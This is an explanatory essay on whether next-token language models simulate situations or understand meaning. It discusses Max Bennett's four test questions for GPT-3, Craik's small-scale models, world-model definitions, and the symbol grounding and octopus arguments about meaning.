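# Simulation and Sequence Prediction: Whether Language Models Learn as People Do

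## Predicting the next word and simulating a situation

A language model is a neural network trained on text to give a probability to each possible next word. Mental simulation means running an inner model of a situation forward to see what would happen, as when someone works out whether a sofa will go round the bend in a staircase before lifting it. Both produce predictions, and people have asked how much the two have in common since about 2020, when OpenAI published the language model GPT-3. Max Bennett argued in his 2023 book *A Brief History of Intelligence* that people often answer a question by simulating, while GPT-3 only predicted text. In an excerpt that Engadget published as *What the evolution of our own brains can tell us*, he grants that the language areas of the brain also seem to predict, and asks whether human language is only prediction.

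### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into 359, 71 and 66291. Tokens are strings that appear often in text, and they need not mean anything on their own. In English, most tokens are close to whole words. Tokenizers split words in other languages into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

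Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are therefore positive and add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. This process can also produce answers to questions, because answers tend to follow questions in the text that people write.

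Training needs a measure of how good a distribution was. That measure is the loss, which for a single token is

loss = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it).

In an example with invented probabilities, a training text contains the words "in my windowless basement I look up and see the ceiling", and a model must predict the word after "the". A model that gives "ceiling" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, using natural logarithms. A model that gives it 0.05, perhaps because "sky" and "stars" so often follow "look up and see the", has a loss of 3.00. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69 to the loss.

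The loss depends only on that one probability. A network might reach 0.6 from stored phrases about basements or from something closer to a floor plan, and the loss would be 0.51 either way. The correct answer is also whichever word comes next in the text. If the writer had put "stars", perhaps in a poem, a high probability for "ceiling" would have produced a high loss.

A neural network consists of many simple, connected arithmetic units, and adjustable numbers called weights determine what it computes. During training, developers average the loss over a batch of tokens, calculate how that average would change if each weight moved slightly, and shift all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. This is called gradient descent, and a method called backpropagation makes the calculation practical. At each position the network receives the true preceding text, even where its top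 prediction was wrong. Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951, in which a player guesses a passage letter by letter and learns the right letter after each miss. Shannon's players guessed wrong most often at the beginnings of words and wherever many continuations were possible.

Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and call the whole stage pretraining. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights and similar adjustable numbers, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. Sentences with the last word missing show what a network could pick up from this training. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "The square root of 4 is", a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies that ends in "flowers", and "The professor said that", followed by "he". A network lowers its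 loss on these by learning a little arithmetic, a little botany and a stereotype about professors. It learns facts about the world and the habits of writers in the same way, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

After pretraining, developers now train models on examples of requests and good responses, which is called instruction tuning, and then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer. A further round rewards answers that a program can check as correct, and models trained this way usually write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the final answer. GPT-3 had only pretraining. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, built it with 175 billion weights and tested it without changing any of them after pretraining. The information GPT-3 needed for a task had to come from pretraining or from the prompt, which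 gave an instruction and sometimes a few dozen worked examples.

### Simulation and the small-scale model

A person can get to "ceiling" without remembering any sentence about basements. The starting state is someone standing in a closed room below ground. The rule of change is that raising the head turns the line of sight upwards, where it stops at the first thing that blocks it. The result is a ceiling. If the house above the basement is gone, the starting state is different and the same rule gives the sky, though hardly anyone has read a sentence about such a place.

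The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the classic statement of this idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He proposed that an organism may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. It could then try out alternatives, choose the best and react to a situation before it arises. Craik divided the process into three steps. A person translates outside events into symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates those back into events, or at least recognises the events when they come. An engineer can design a bridge this way and know that it will bear a train, without building several bridges and driving a train over each.

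The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had a similar idea before Craik. In 1896 he described reasoning as forming a diagram of what the premises assert and carrying out mental experiments on it, according to *What are mental models?*, a web page on the theory that psychologists later built on such ideas.

Craik's favourite comparison was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of pulleys on levers. It adds oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rises and falls as the water does at a given place. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but it has the same "relation-structure" as the tide, Craik's term for working in the same way in the respects that matter. On this account, simulation doesn't require mental imagery, so someone who reports none may still be simulating. Craik also expected every such model to break down at some point, because a model differs from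 the thing it imitates and will eventually show a property that the thing lacks. He offered all this as a hypothesis and called the evidence from anatomy and physiology scanty.

Craik's chapter opens with the power of thought to predict events. He saw simulating as one way of predicting, and he thought that calculating machines did it too. It is therefore awkward to ask anyone to choose between prediction and simulation, because prediction is a task and simulation is a way of doing it.

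### States and world models

Researchers in AI call an inner model of this sort a world model: an internal representation of the state of some domain, together with a way of working out how that state changes. The state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. In chess it is the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few facts about the past, such as whether a king has already moved. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the rule of change as a probability distribution,

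s(t+1) ~ p( · | s(t), a(t)),

which means that the next state depends on the present state and on the action taken, possibly with some chance involved. An agent often receives only a partial observation of the state. Written text is very partial in this respect. A story about a basement seldom mentions that the basement has a floor.

The term "world model" has no settled use. Zhu finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and programs that mainly choose actions, and adopts a broad definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, wanted a definition that an experimenter could check. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into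 motor commands. The network's internal activity may encode the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. They count this as a world model if a simple function, such as a weighted sum of the network's activity, recovers the position. The model counts as learned only if an equally simple function of the camera image fails to recover the position, because otherwise that information was already easy to extract from the input.

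Li and colleagues' definition covers only the state, setting aside whether a network can also work out the results of actions. A network could therefore pass their test without being able to simulate how a situation unfolds. Finding that a network encodes the position on a game board is good evidence for one half of a world model, but simulation also requires the ability to work out how actions change that position.

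### Task, mechanism and experience

Arguments about language models often treat three questions as one: what the developers trained the system to do, what mechanism it ended up with, and what experience it learned from. For a pretrained language model, we know the task exactly (lowering the loss on the next token) and the experience in outline (a great deal of text), but neither settles what the mechanism is.

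Keller and Eisenmann object to the common inference that a system trained on a simple objective must have simple inner processing. They reply that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships. A simple objective can therefore lead to elaborate machinery, but showing that next-token prediction has done so in a particular network takes evidence from inside the network or from well-chosen tests. Keller and Eisenmann also draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system must cover the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical material it runs on. Engineers wrote a language model's objective and know its hardware down to the logic gates, but they mostly don't know its procedure.

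Three examples help to separate the questions of whether a system simulates, what task it performs, and what experience it learns from. Kelvin's tide predictor simulates, though nobody trained it and it has no experience. A pupil who has memorized a proof has had years of human experience but may recite the proof without simulating anything. A network that predicts the next frame of a video has much the same form of task as a language model but learns from quite different experience.

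The answers constrain each other somewhat, because a network can hardly learn a rule for how things change if that rule left no trace in its training data. Zhu points out that nobody designed next-token prediction to teach how environments change, but the text is full of actions and their consequences, so a model may learn some of this anyway.

People and language models differ in task and experience, and may well differ in mechanism, so differences between their answers are hard to interpret. If a person says "ceiling" and GPT-3 says something else, GPT-3 may be unable to simulate the situation. The reason could equally be that its training rewarded likely text over true statements, or that the person has been in a basement and GPT-3 has not.

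### Understanding as an ability and as an inner model

The word "understand" causes a similar difficulty. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) sort existing accounts of understanding into two main families. On ability-based accounts, understanding something means performing well with it across the right range of cases. On model-based accounts, it means having the right internal representation or procedure.

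They illustrate the split with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of real measurements and scores 83% on a test. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², half the acceleration due to gravity times the square of the time. It ignores air resistance and scores 76%. Someone who thinks understanding consists in scoring well on tests will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who treats scores as only indirect evidence of understanding will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. The two can agree on every fact about the programs and still disagree about which one understands falling objects better.

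Testing new cases closes much of this gap. If the table lists only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no entry for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION returns about 31 metres. Defenders of the ability view can therefore favour EQUATION too, as long as they count generalisation as an ability. But in some domains a table can cover every case. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, and they see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. No further question about tic-tac-toe would reveal that it was using a table. Language allows far too many sentences for a complete table, so tests on new material are more informative there. A system can still pass many of them with heuristics, which are shortcuts that give right answers over a range of cases without following the general rule.

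Defenders of the model view have to say which inner properties count as understanding and how to detect them. Those properties must also guide what the system does. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who regularly misapplies it; few of us would say that this person understands the law. Some recent accounts therefore make performance part of understanding. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) holds that a system understands a property of its target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks that current deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured" and falls short of the unified understanding science aims for.

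The choice matters in practice. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe a doctor with a puzzling patient and a model that scores 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnoses. The model could achieve that score while relying heavily on shortcuts, and the doctor needs to know whether it understands this disease in this patient. They conclude that one has to look at the process that produced the answer.

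Some philosophers add a condition about history that makes experience relevant again. They hold that a representation is about strawberries only if it has the right causal connection to strawberries. They could accept that a language model has both the ability and the inner model and still deny that it understands. Chen and colleagues report the usual reply, that the model is connected to strawberries through the people who wrote its training text, at least some of whom had encountered strawberries. Critics answer that an indirect connection is not enough, and that the system needs its own senses and body, or an intention to communicate.

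## Bennett's argument that people simulate and GPT-3 does not

Max Bennett is an entrepreneur who taught himself neuroscience. He co-founded Alby, a start-up that adds language models to shopping websites, according to *What Brains of the Past Teach Us About the AI of the Future*. He wrote *A Brief History of Intelligence* because he was puzzled that AI could write essays while no robot could do the dishes. He looked for an explanation in the order in which brains acquired their abilities.

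### Simulation before language

Bennett divides the brain's evolution into five breakthroughs. Early worm-like animals could steer towards good things and away from bad ones, and early vertebrates could learn by trial and error. Early mammals could also simulate. Primates later modeled minds, including their own, and humans added language. In his account, simulation evolved more than 100 million years before language.

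Bennett argues for the mammalian step in The Cognitive Revolution's *A Brief History of Biological and Artificial Intelligence with Max Bennett*, an interview from early 2024. About 150 million years ago, small mammals that hid from dinosaurs in burrows acquired the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons that now covers most of the human brain. His main evidence that simulation came with the neocortex is from rats. A rat in a maze often stops where the path divides and looks one way, then the other. The neuroscientist David Redish recorded the rat's place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that normally fire only when the animal is at one particular spot. During these pauses, cells for spots further along the maze also fired in sequence, first along one path and then along another, before the rat chose.

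Some animals also learn from actions they did not take. Monkeys that play rock against paper and lose shift towards scissors, which would have won. If they learned only from what they had done, they would avoid rock and favour paper and scissors equally.

Bennett treats planning, this kind of learning and memory for past events as uses of a single ability to represent a state of the world other than the present one. He calls the scheme a first approximation and offers evidence against it. In Brain Inspired's *BI 181 Max Bennett* (2023), he mentions an unreplicated study in which fish seemed to learn in a way that should require an inner model. Birds also appear to plan, using a brain structure that looks nothing like a neocortex. His argument about GPT-3 depends on simulation being older than language, and the rats are good evidence that it is. It hardly matters to that argument which part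 of the brain does the simulating or whether fish can do it.

Words came much later, and Bennett argues that they work by triggering simulations in other people. A hunter can come home and report that the red snake is edible and the green one is dangerous, and listeners can add this to their own mental picture of the area without meeting either snake.

In Arbesman's podcast *The Orthogonal Bet*, Bennett argues that children learn language by tying symbols to a simulation they already have, and he considers this the foundation of language learning. He gives the example of a child who cannot yet speak and who looks back and forth between a cup and a parent to check that both are paying attention to it. Bennett considers this shared attention hardwired. When the parent says "cup", the child attaches the sound to the cup in its inner model. GPT-3, by contrast, learned its words from sequences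 of text.

### The four questions

To show the difference, Bennett starts with phrases that anyone can finish without thinking, such as "Roses are red, violets are". He then gives four that he expects readers to pause over, which he also gave to GPT-3 in June 2022.

| Opening, shortened | GPT-3's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| If 3x + 1 = 3, then x equals | 1 | 2/3 |
| In my windowless basement I look toward the sky and see | a light, which is a star | the ceiling |
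| He threw the baseball 100 feet above my head; I jumped and | caught it | missed it |
| Driving from New York to LA, an hour after Chicago I finally | see the Pacific Ocean | anything an hour beyond Chicago |

Solving the equation takes two steps, subtracting 1 from each side to get 3x = 2 and then dividing by 3. GPT-3's answer would make the left side 4 instead of 3. For the other questions, Bennett thinks people briefly picture the basement or the ball, or look for their position on a mental map of America. On that map, they would be roughly 2,000 miles from the Pacific.

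Bennett also describes the algebra as an inner simulation of shifting values. Craik would have agreed that it is simulation, since he thought that calculating machines simulate. But if simulation includes moving symbols according to rules, then people do much of it in writing, where a language model could find examples.

Bennett discusses arithmetic at greater length. An adult holds up two fingers, or two stones, and says "two", does the same for three, and names operations such as adding. A child who hears "three add one" can then put up three fingers, put up one more and count them. The child gets what people have labelled "four", and gets the same result with imagined fingers. Bennett points out that nothing forces an imaginary hand to behave like a real one, and argues that it does because the inner simulation accurately copies how things work. He grants that GPT-3 can complete "1 + 1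 =" because it has seen it so often, and that people who answer without thinking do the same. But people can then check the answer by simulating, which in his view GPT-3 cannot do.

### The argument in steps

Bennett does not set his argument out formally, but it can take this form:

1. People have an automatic system for predicting words and also an inner simulation, and they answer questions like these four by simulating.
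2. A system that simulated these situations accurately would answer the questions correctly.
3. GPT-3 answered all four incorrectly.
4. Therefore GPT-3 does not simulate these situations.
5. Children learn words and arithmetic by tying symbols to a simulation they already have, while GPT-3 learned from sequences of text.
6. Therefore people learn and use language, including the language of mathematics, in a way that GPT-3 does not.

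The conclusion covers both learning and use. The claim about learning depends on step 5 and would hold even if GPT-3 had answered every question correctly, because nobody showed it a cup. The claim about use depends on the wrong answers.

### What four wrong answers can show

Four answers are a small sample. A model's output is partly random, so asking again may produce a different answer. If GPT-3 got such questions right 40% of the time, it would still miss four in a row about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). By the usual 5% standard, four misses cannot rule out even a 50% success rate. Bennett also chose the questions himself. However, he calls the result neither surprising nor novel, because such systems were already well known to struggle with common sense, and he offers the four answers as illustrations of that.

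The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Few people in a windowless basement would write that they looked toward the sky, and anyone who did might be writing a poem or describing a dream. The words "I finally" lead a reader to expect an arrival. An exaggerated story about a ball 100 feet up could easily end in a catch. GPT-3's answers are reasonable guesses at how a piece of writing would continue, except for its answer of 1 to the equation, which is bad in any kind of writing. Bennett's readers know that he is asking about the real world, but nothing in the prompts indicates this.

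Even if GPT-3 could not work out what is above someone in a basement, it might still have had an inner model that was inaccurate, covered other subjects, or had little influence on its output. A chess program with a faulty rule for castling would make mistakes about castling while tracking the rest of the board perfectly. Step 4 is therefore justified only if it means that GPT-3 did not simulate these situations accurately and use the result, rather than that it had no inner model at all.

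Another of Bennett's examples makes it even harder to infer from an error that GPT-3 does not simulate. Tom W. is meek, likes soft music and wears glasses, and most people say he is more likely to be a librarian than a construction worker. Bennett supposes that there are a hundred construction workers for every librarian, and that 95% of librarians and 5% of construction workers are meek. There would then be about five meek construction workers for each meek librarian (100 × 0.05 = 5, against 0.95). He thinks people get this wrong because they simulate, imagining a meek man and comparing him with an imagined librarian. He therefore takes a wrong answer here as a sign of simulation, although he takes GPT-3's wrong answer in the basement example as a sign that it has not simulated.

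### Errors that people and GPT-3 share

Bennett thinks the best evidence that people have both systems comes from experiments that set one against the other. He uses two questions from the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether someone can hold back a first answer and think. The first says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and asks what the ball costs. If the ball costs b, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so b is five cents, but most people first think of ten cents. The second asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Each machine takes five minutes to make one widget, so the answer is still five minutes, though 100 minutes is tempting. In December 2022, GPT-3 answered ten cents and 100 minutes.

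This fits Bennett's picture well. If people have a word predictor similar to GPT-3 and rely on it when they answer quickly, they should make GPT-3's mistakes. Bennett also gives a reason why people might not simulate every time. He calls simulating "astronomically more computationally expensive" than the older trial-and-error system, in a passage quoted in *Robots Doing Dishes, Or My Review Of Max Bennett's A Brief History* (cm, 2025).

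People and GPT-3 both answer "ten cents," so the error alone reveals little about whoever made it. We don't conclude that a person who says "ten cents" has no inner simulation, because many people find the right answer when they think again. A fair comparison would give GPT-3 the same chance. GPT-3 may also have learned the mistake from articles about the bat-and-ball problem, which usually print the tempting answer next to the right one.

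Antikythera's *Generality* explains quick and considered answers with one system instead of two. A network that has to answer at once replies reflexively and gets trick questions wrong. If the same network has time to write out intermediate results, plans and what-ifs, it can produce a better, reasoned answer. On this view, a person who stops to think about the bat-and-ball problem is running the same predictor for more steps. GPT-3's two mistakes fit this account as well as Bennett's, so they cannot show that people have a separate simulator.

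### GPT-4 and its successors

In July 2024 Bennett discussed newer models with the neuroscientist David Eagleman in *How did human brains get runaway intelligence?* He said he would have expected language models to fail on questions like the one about the baseball, and that they did until GPT-4, which "answers these common sense questions really well". *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* makes a similar comparison. An earlier model's answer to a question about how to stack some household objects was to balance a nail on a bottle and then some eggs on the nail. According to the caption, GPT-4 has more common sense than previous models.

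If wrong answers supported Bennett's claim, these right ones must count against it. Let H be the hypothesis that a given model has no inner simulation. Before a test, the probability of H is an average of what it would be after a wrong answer and after a right one, weighted by how likely each answer is:

P(H) = P(H | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(H | right) × P(right).

If a wrong answer would raise the probability of H, a right answer must lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. A right answer is weaker evidence if the question may have been in the model's training data, a problem Bennett raises in judging these systems. GPT-4's success is also weak evidence about GPT-3, which may have been as limited as he thought. But it does count against any general claim that a system trained mainly on text cannot acquire an inner simulation.

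Bennett replies that GPT-4 solves these problems in a completely different way from human brains. He says the same about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and intend. He argues that scientists define theory of mind by its mechanism, imagining oneself in someone else's place, so a high score on word problems does not show that GPT-4 has it. He is "quite confident" that GPT-4 does not do what primates do.

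So by 2024 Bennett takes his claim to be about mechanism. As a claim about performance, it was roughly true of GPT-3 and is false of GPT-4, by his own report. GPT-4's right answers don't refute the claim about mechanism, but GPT-3's wrong answers lose most of their value as evidence for it. If a model can get the ball question right without simulating, the answers to such questions are a poor guide to whether it simulates, and Bennett needs another kind of evidence.

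Bennett mostly points to a difference in training. People reason about others by consulting their own minds, while a language model generalises from millions of word problems about what people know and do. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle what procedure the model learned, and Bennett concedes that it probably builds "some form of model" of how people act. Nor does he flatly deny that word predictors can simulate. He told The Cognitive Revolution that one could imagine chaining language models together so that one decides when to stop and think, another lays out possible futures and a third judges the outcomes, though he left open how well this would work.

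Bernstein (2024), in *Looking for Rosie*, objects to the whole approach. Modern aircraft fly very differently from birds, and he expects advanced AI to have just as little in common with the brain. Bennett could accept this and still be right that the mechanisms differ. But Bennett also thinks that birds plan with a quite different structure from the mammalian neocortex. This suggests that different mechanisms can do a similar job, so a system that works unlike a human brain may still simulate.

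Bennett thinks the difference in mechanism matters because it should affect performance in some situations. He accepts in *The Orthogonal Bet* that larger models may manage without a grounded simulation in many practical uses. But he would still worry about using a language model in a robot that helps elderly people at home, where it could misjudge what they mean or know. If he is right about the mechanism, success on written questions should transfer poorly to situations unlike those questions.

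Other writers later drew the 2022 inference from newer mistakes. GPT-4 failed to see that changing 7*4 to 7*6 would fix a sum, and when asked for a poem whose last line reversed its first, it finished with "Crowd the across voice his heard I". Newport, in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, argues that GPT-4 failed because these tasks require one to simulate the future. The question in *Exploring GPT4′s world model* is how long thirty friends take to walk to school through a forest if three friends take 24 minutes. GPT-4 got it wrong, and the writer concludes that it has learned knowledge without a world model. Another possible explanation, at least for the poem, is that GPT-4 had to commit to a first line before trying out the last and couldn't cross it out and start again, as a human poet can.

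Eagleman was more careful and tested GPT-4 on theory-of-mind questions that he had invented and thought were new. By his estimate, it got roughly 60% of them right, but it also made mistakes that no person who understood other minds would make, and he remained undecided. This mixed record could come from a partial inner model or from a large stock of heuristics.

Later comparisons are mixed too. *INTUIT*, by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, tested physical and social common sense with new program-generated stories, which make remembered answers less useful. The 147 people in the study generally did better than GPT-4o, two smaller GPT models and the reasoning model o3-mini. AI developers have since released much stronger models. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that some newer models did worse than older ones on a new test. But elementary algebra, at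 least, no longer distinguishes people from language models. The same article reports that an amateur, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem of Paul Erdős's about sets of whole numbers, and that the main idea came from the model.

Bennett has meanwhile put more weight on how systems learn. He told Eagleman that AI still could not take in new information without overwriting the old (continual learning), and that it lacked world models that let a system form hypotheses and test them by acting. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview, he said that a person told that one plus one equals four tries to fit this into what they already know and rejects it if it won't fit. A network trained on the same statement just adjusts its weights. These differences may well be important, but they are separate from the one his four questions were meant to expose. A person can answer "the ceiling"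 without testing a hypothesis or remembering the question the next day, so a language model could lack both abilities and still simulate a basement.

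## The case that predicting text is not understanding

Bennett inferred from GPT-3's wrong answers that it did not simulate, so his argument weakened when later models got such questions right. Other critics rely less on mistakes. Some hold that text lacks whatever gives words their meaning, some that a successful prediction explains nothing, and some that text leaves out most of the physical world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers thought that a model trained only on text could gain some real understanding of language.

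### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown characters. An adult might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, by drawing on a first language and a knowledge of what people tend to write about. Harnad thought the task impossible for someone with no first language, and he believed a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in this position. Its symbols mean something to the people who use it, as the words in a book do to readers, but nothing to the program itself. The symbol grounding problem is how to connect such symbols to something other than more symbols.

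Harnad sketched a solution to the problem. In his account, a person's senses form copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, which are enough to tell one horse from another. The person also learns to detect the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. People can then learn other words from descriptions, as long as the chain of definitions ends in words learned through the senses. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description that a zebra is a striped horse, and can recognise the first zebra they meet.

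Harnad also suggested that neural networks could learn the features. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, points out that his target was older AI, which applied explicit rules to symbols. Language models are neural networks, but his argument still applies to text-only models because they receive tokens, while the networks he proposed would receive sensory input. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad accordingly denies that ChatGPT understands, though he admits he is surprised by how much it can do. He prefers a test that would require a robot to match people's abilities with things as well as with words. He adds that understanding must also feel like something, as it does when a person understands that the cat is on the mat, and he accepts that even the robot test could not show whether a machine has this feeling.

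### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller apply the problem to language models. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across. They write the relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent it can serve. Understanding e means recovering i. A model that learns only from text is given many e's but never an i, so in their view it has nothing to learn the relation from, however much text it is given.

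Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages by undersea cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics but has never seen either island taps the cable, and in time it can predict B's replies very well. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes smoothly. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus can only reuse something B once said in response to similarly worded messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

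Present chatbots give sensible advice about bears and could probably improve the catapult, so the story has turned out to be a poor forecast of what a text predictor would fail at. One reason chatbots can do this is that the web contains a great deal about bears, sticks and levers, while A and B mostly exchanged trivial news. But Bender and Koller say that the amount of text is irrelevant, so they could reply that the chatbot gives useful advice without meaning anything by it. They similarly write that a model trained on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion if it translated as well as one trained on matched translations, but then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. If they can say this about any task, no success with text can count against them, and the dispute is about how to define meaning.

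Bender and Koller make a more revealing concession about computer code. They consider it impossible for a model that learns from all the Java programs on GitHub to work out what a program would output, because the code alone does not include its results. Colleagues objected that programmers also post unit tests, which state the output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a model could learn the meaning of Java from these, provided its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. But it is not obvious that a model needs this help. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a formal result by Merrill and colleagues, who found that assertions in text let a learner emulate meaning in languages where, roughly, an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. English fails that condition, since the meanings of "it"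 and "here" change with the context. But ordinary text is still full of passages that work a little like unit tests, such as recipes, repair manuals and accident reports, which state what someone did and what happened next.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give another version of the argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a language model's sentences have no literal meaning because the model lacks the necessary intentions. In their example, Sita sees what she takes to be an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The thing is a cricket bat, and everyone around her can see it and takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Her intention therefore helps to determine what her words mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this holds for all words, because a sound means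 something only under a convention and the speaker's intention determines which convention applies.

Their version is harder to answer by appeal to the language community. We can talk about Aristotle without having met him because our use of his name goes back through other people to someone who had. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as the prevailing view of reference in philosophy. This view supports the reply that a language model is connected to things through the writers of its training text. But the community uses "bat" for both the animal and the cricket bat, so its usage cannot determine which one a given sentence is about. It is unclear whether anything inside the model plays the role of Sita's intention. If the model's internal activity differs when it writes about the animal and when it writes about the cricket bat, and that difference controls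 what it writes next, the difference could at least be a candidate for that role.

### Meaning as a concept's relation to other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the definition of meaning behind the octopus thought experiment. They argue that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, the way the concept relates to other concepts. A postage stamp, in their example, could be made of glass, exist only online, or be larger than a house for very large packages. People would still recognise it as a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get it delivered. Nobody learned the word by surveying all the things it could apply to. People also think about things that do not exist, such as an accordion the size of an aphid, and most of us can use the equation *f* = *ma* without being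 able to say what mass ultimately is.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some words and irrelevant for others. On this view the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but may have other parts, just as people who used the word "water" before anyone knew about H₂O had part of that concept. They also explain how text could teach conceptual roles. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the writing, much as astronomers can infer gravity from the moon's movements.

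The same pattern of relations between words can fit more than one world. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in every book ever written, the relations between the words would stay the same, and a reader who had never experienced physical space could not tell which version was correct. But this reader might need very little extra information. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a small grid world written out as text. The model then used other direction words correctly, even when the experimenters rotated the whole grid, but failed when they scrambled the words' relations to one another. Apparently GPT-3 had learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to match them to the grid.

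Relations in text are less useful for telling opposites apart, because opposites occur in similar sentences. A model can easily place "small" too close to "big". In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' internal vectors for sensory adjectives were closer to a synonym than to an opposite. Guessing would score 50%, and the best model, the older text-only BERT, scored 72%. Piantadosi and Hill's account requires more than closeness between vectors. If a concept's role includes the conclusions people draw from it, a system has to know that a small suitcase will not hold a big trophy.

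### What learning from images has changed

Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only on form, and accepted that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or other grounding data. Many current models learn from images, so the argument doesn't cover them. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that next-token prediction can connect words to things. In a small artificial setting, models received one token for a thing in the surroundings and another for the word for it. The first token lowered the surprisal (the loss on a single token) of the second by more than how often the two occurred together could explain.

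How much images help is less clear. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Seven scales were general, such as how exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and five concerned movements of body parts. The table shows the number of scales on which the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, identify which models had learned from images.

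| Model | Learned from images | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Harnad would expect the decline from left to right, since text should be least informative about what bodies do. These figures give less clear evidence that learning from images helps. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, but it was also stronger in many other ways, and Gemini, which had learned from images, did not reach the human level on any sensory scale. However, Xu and colleagues found that the models with visual training matched people better on scales related to vision.

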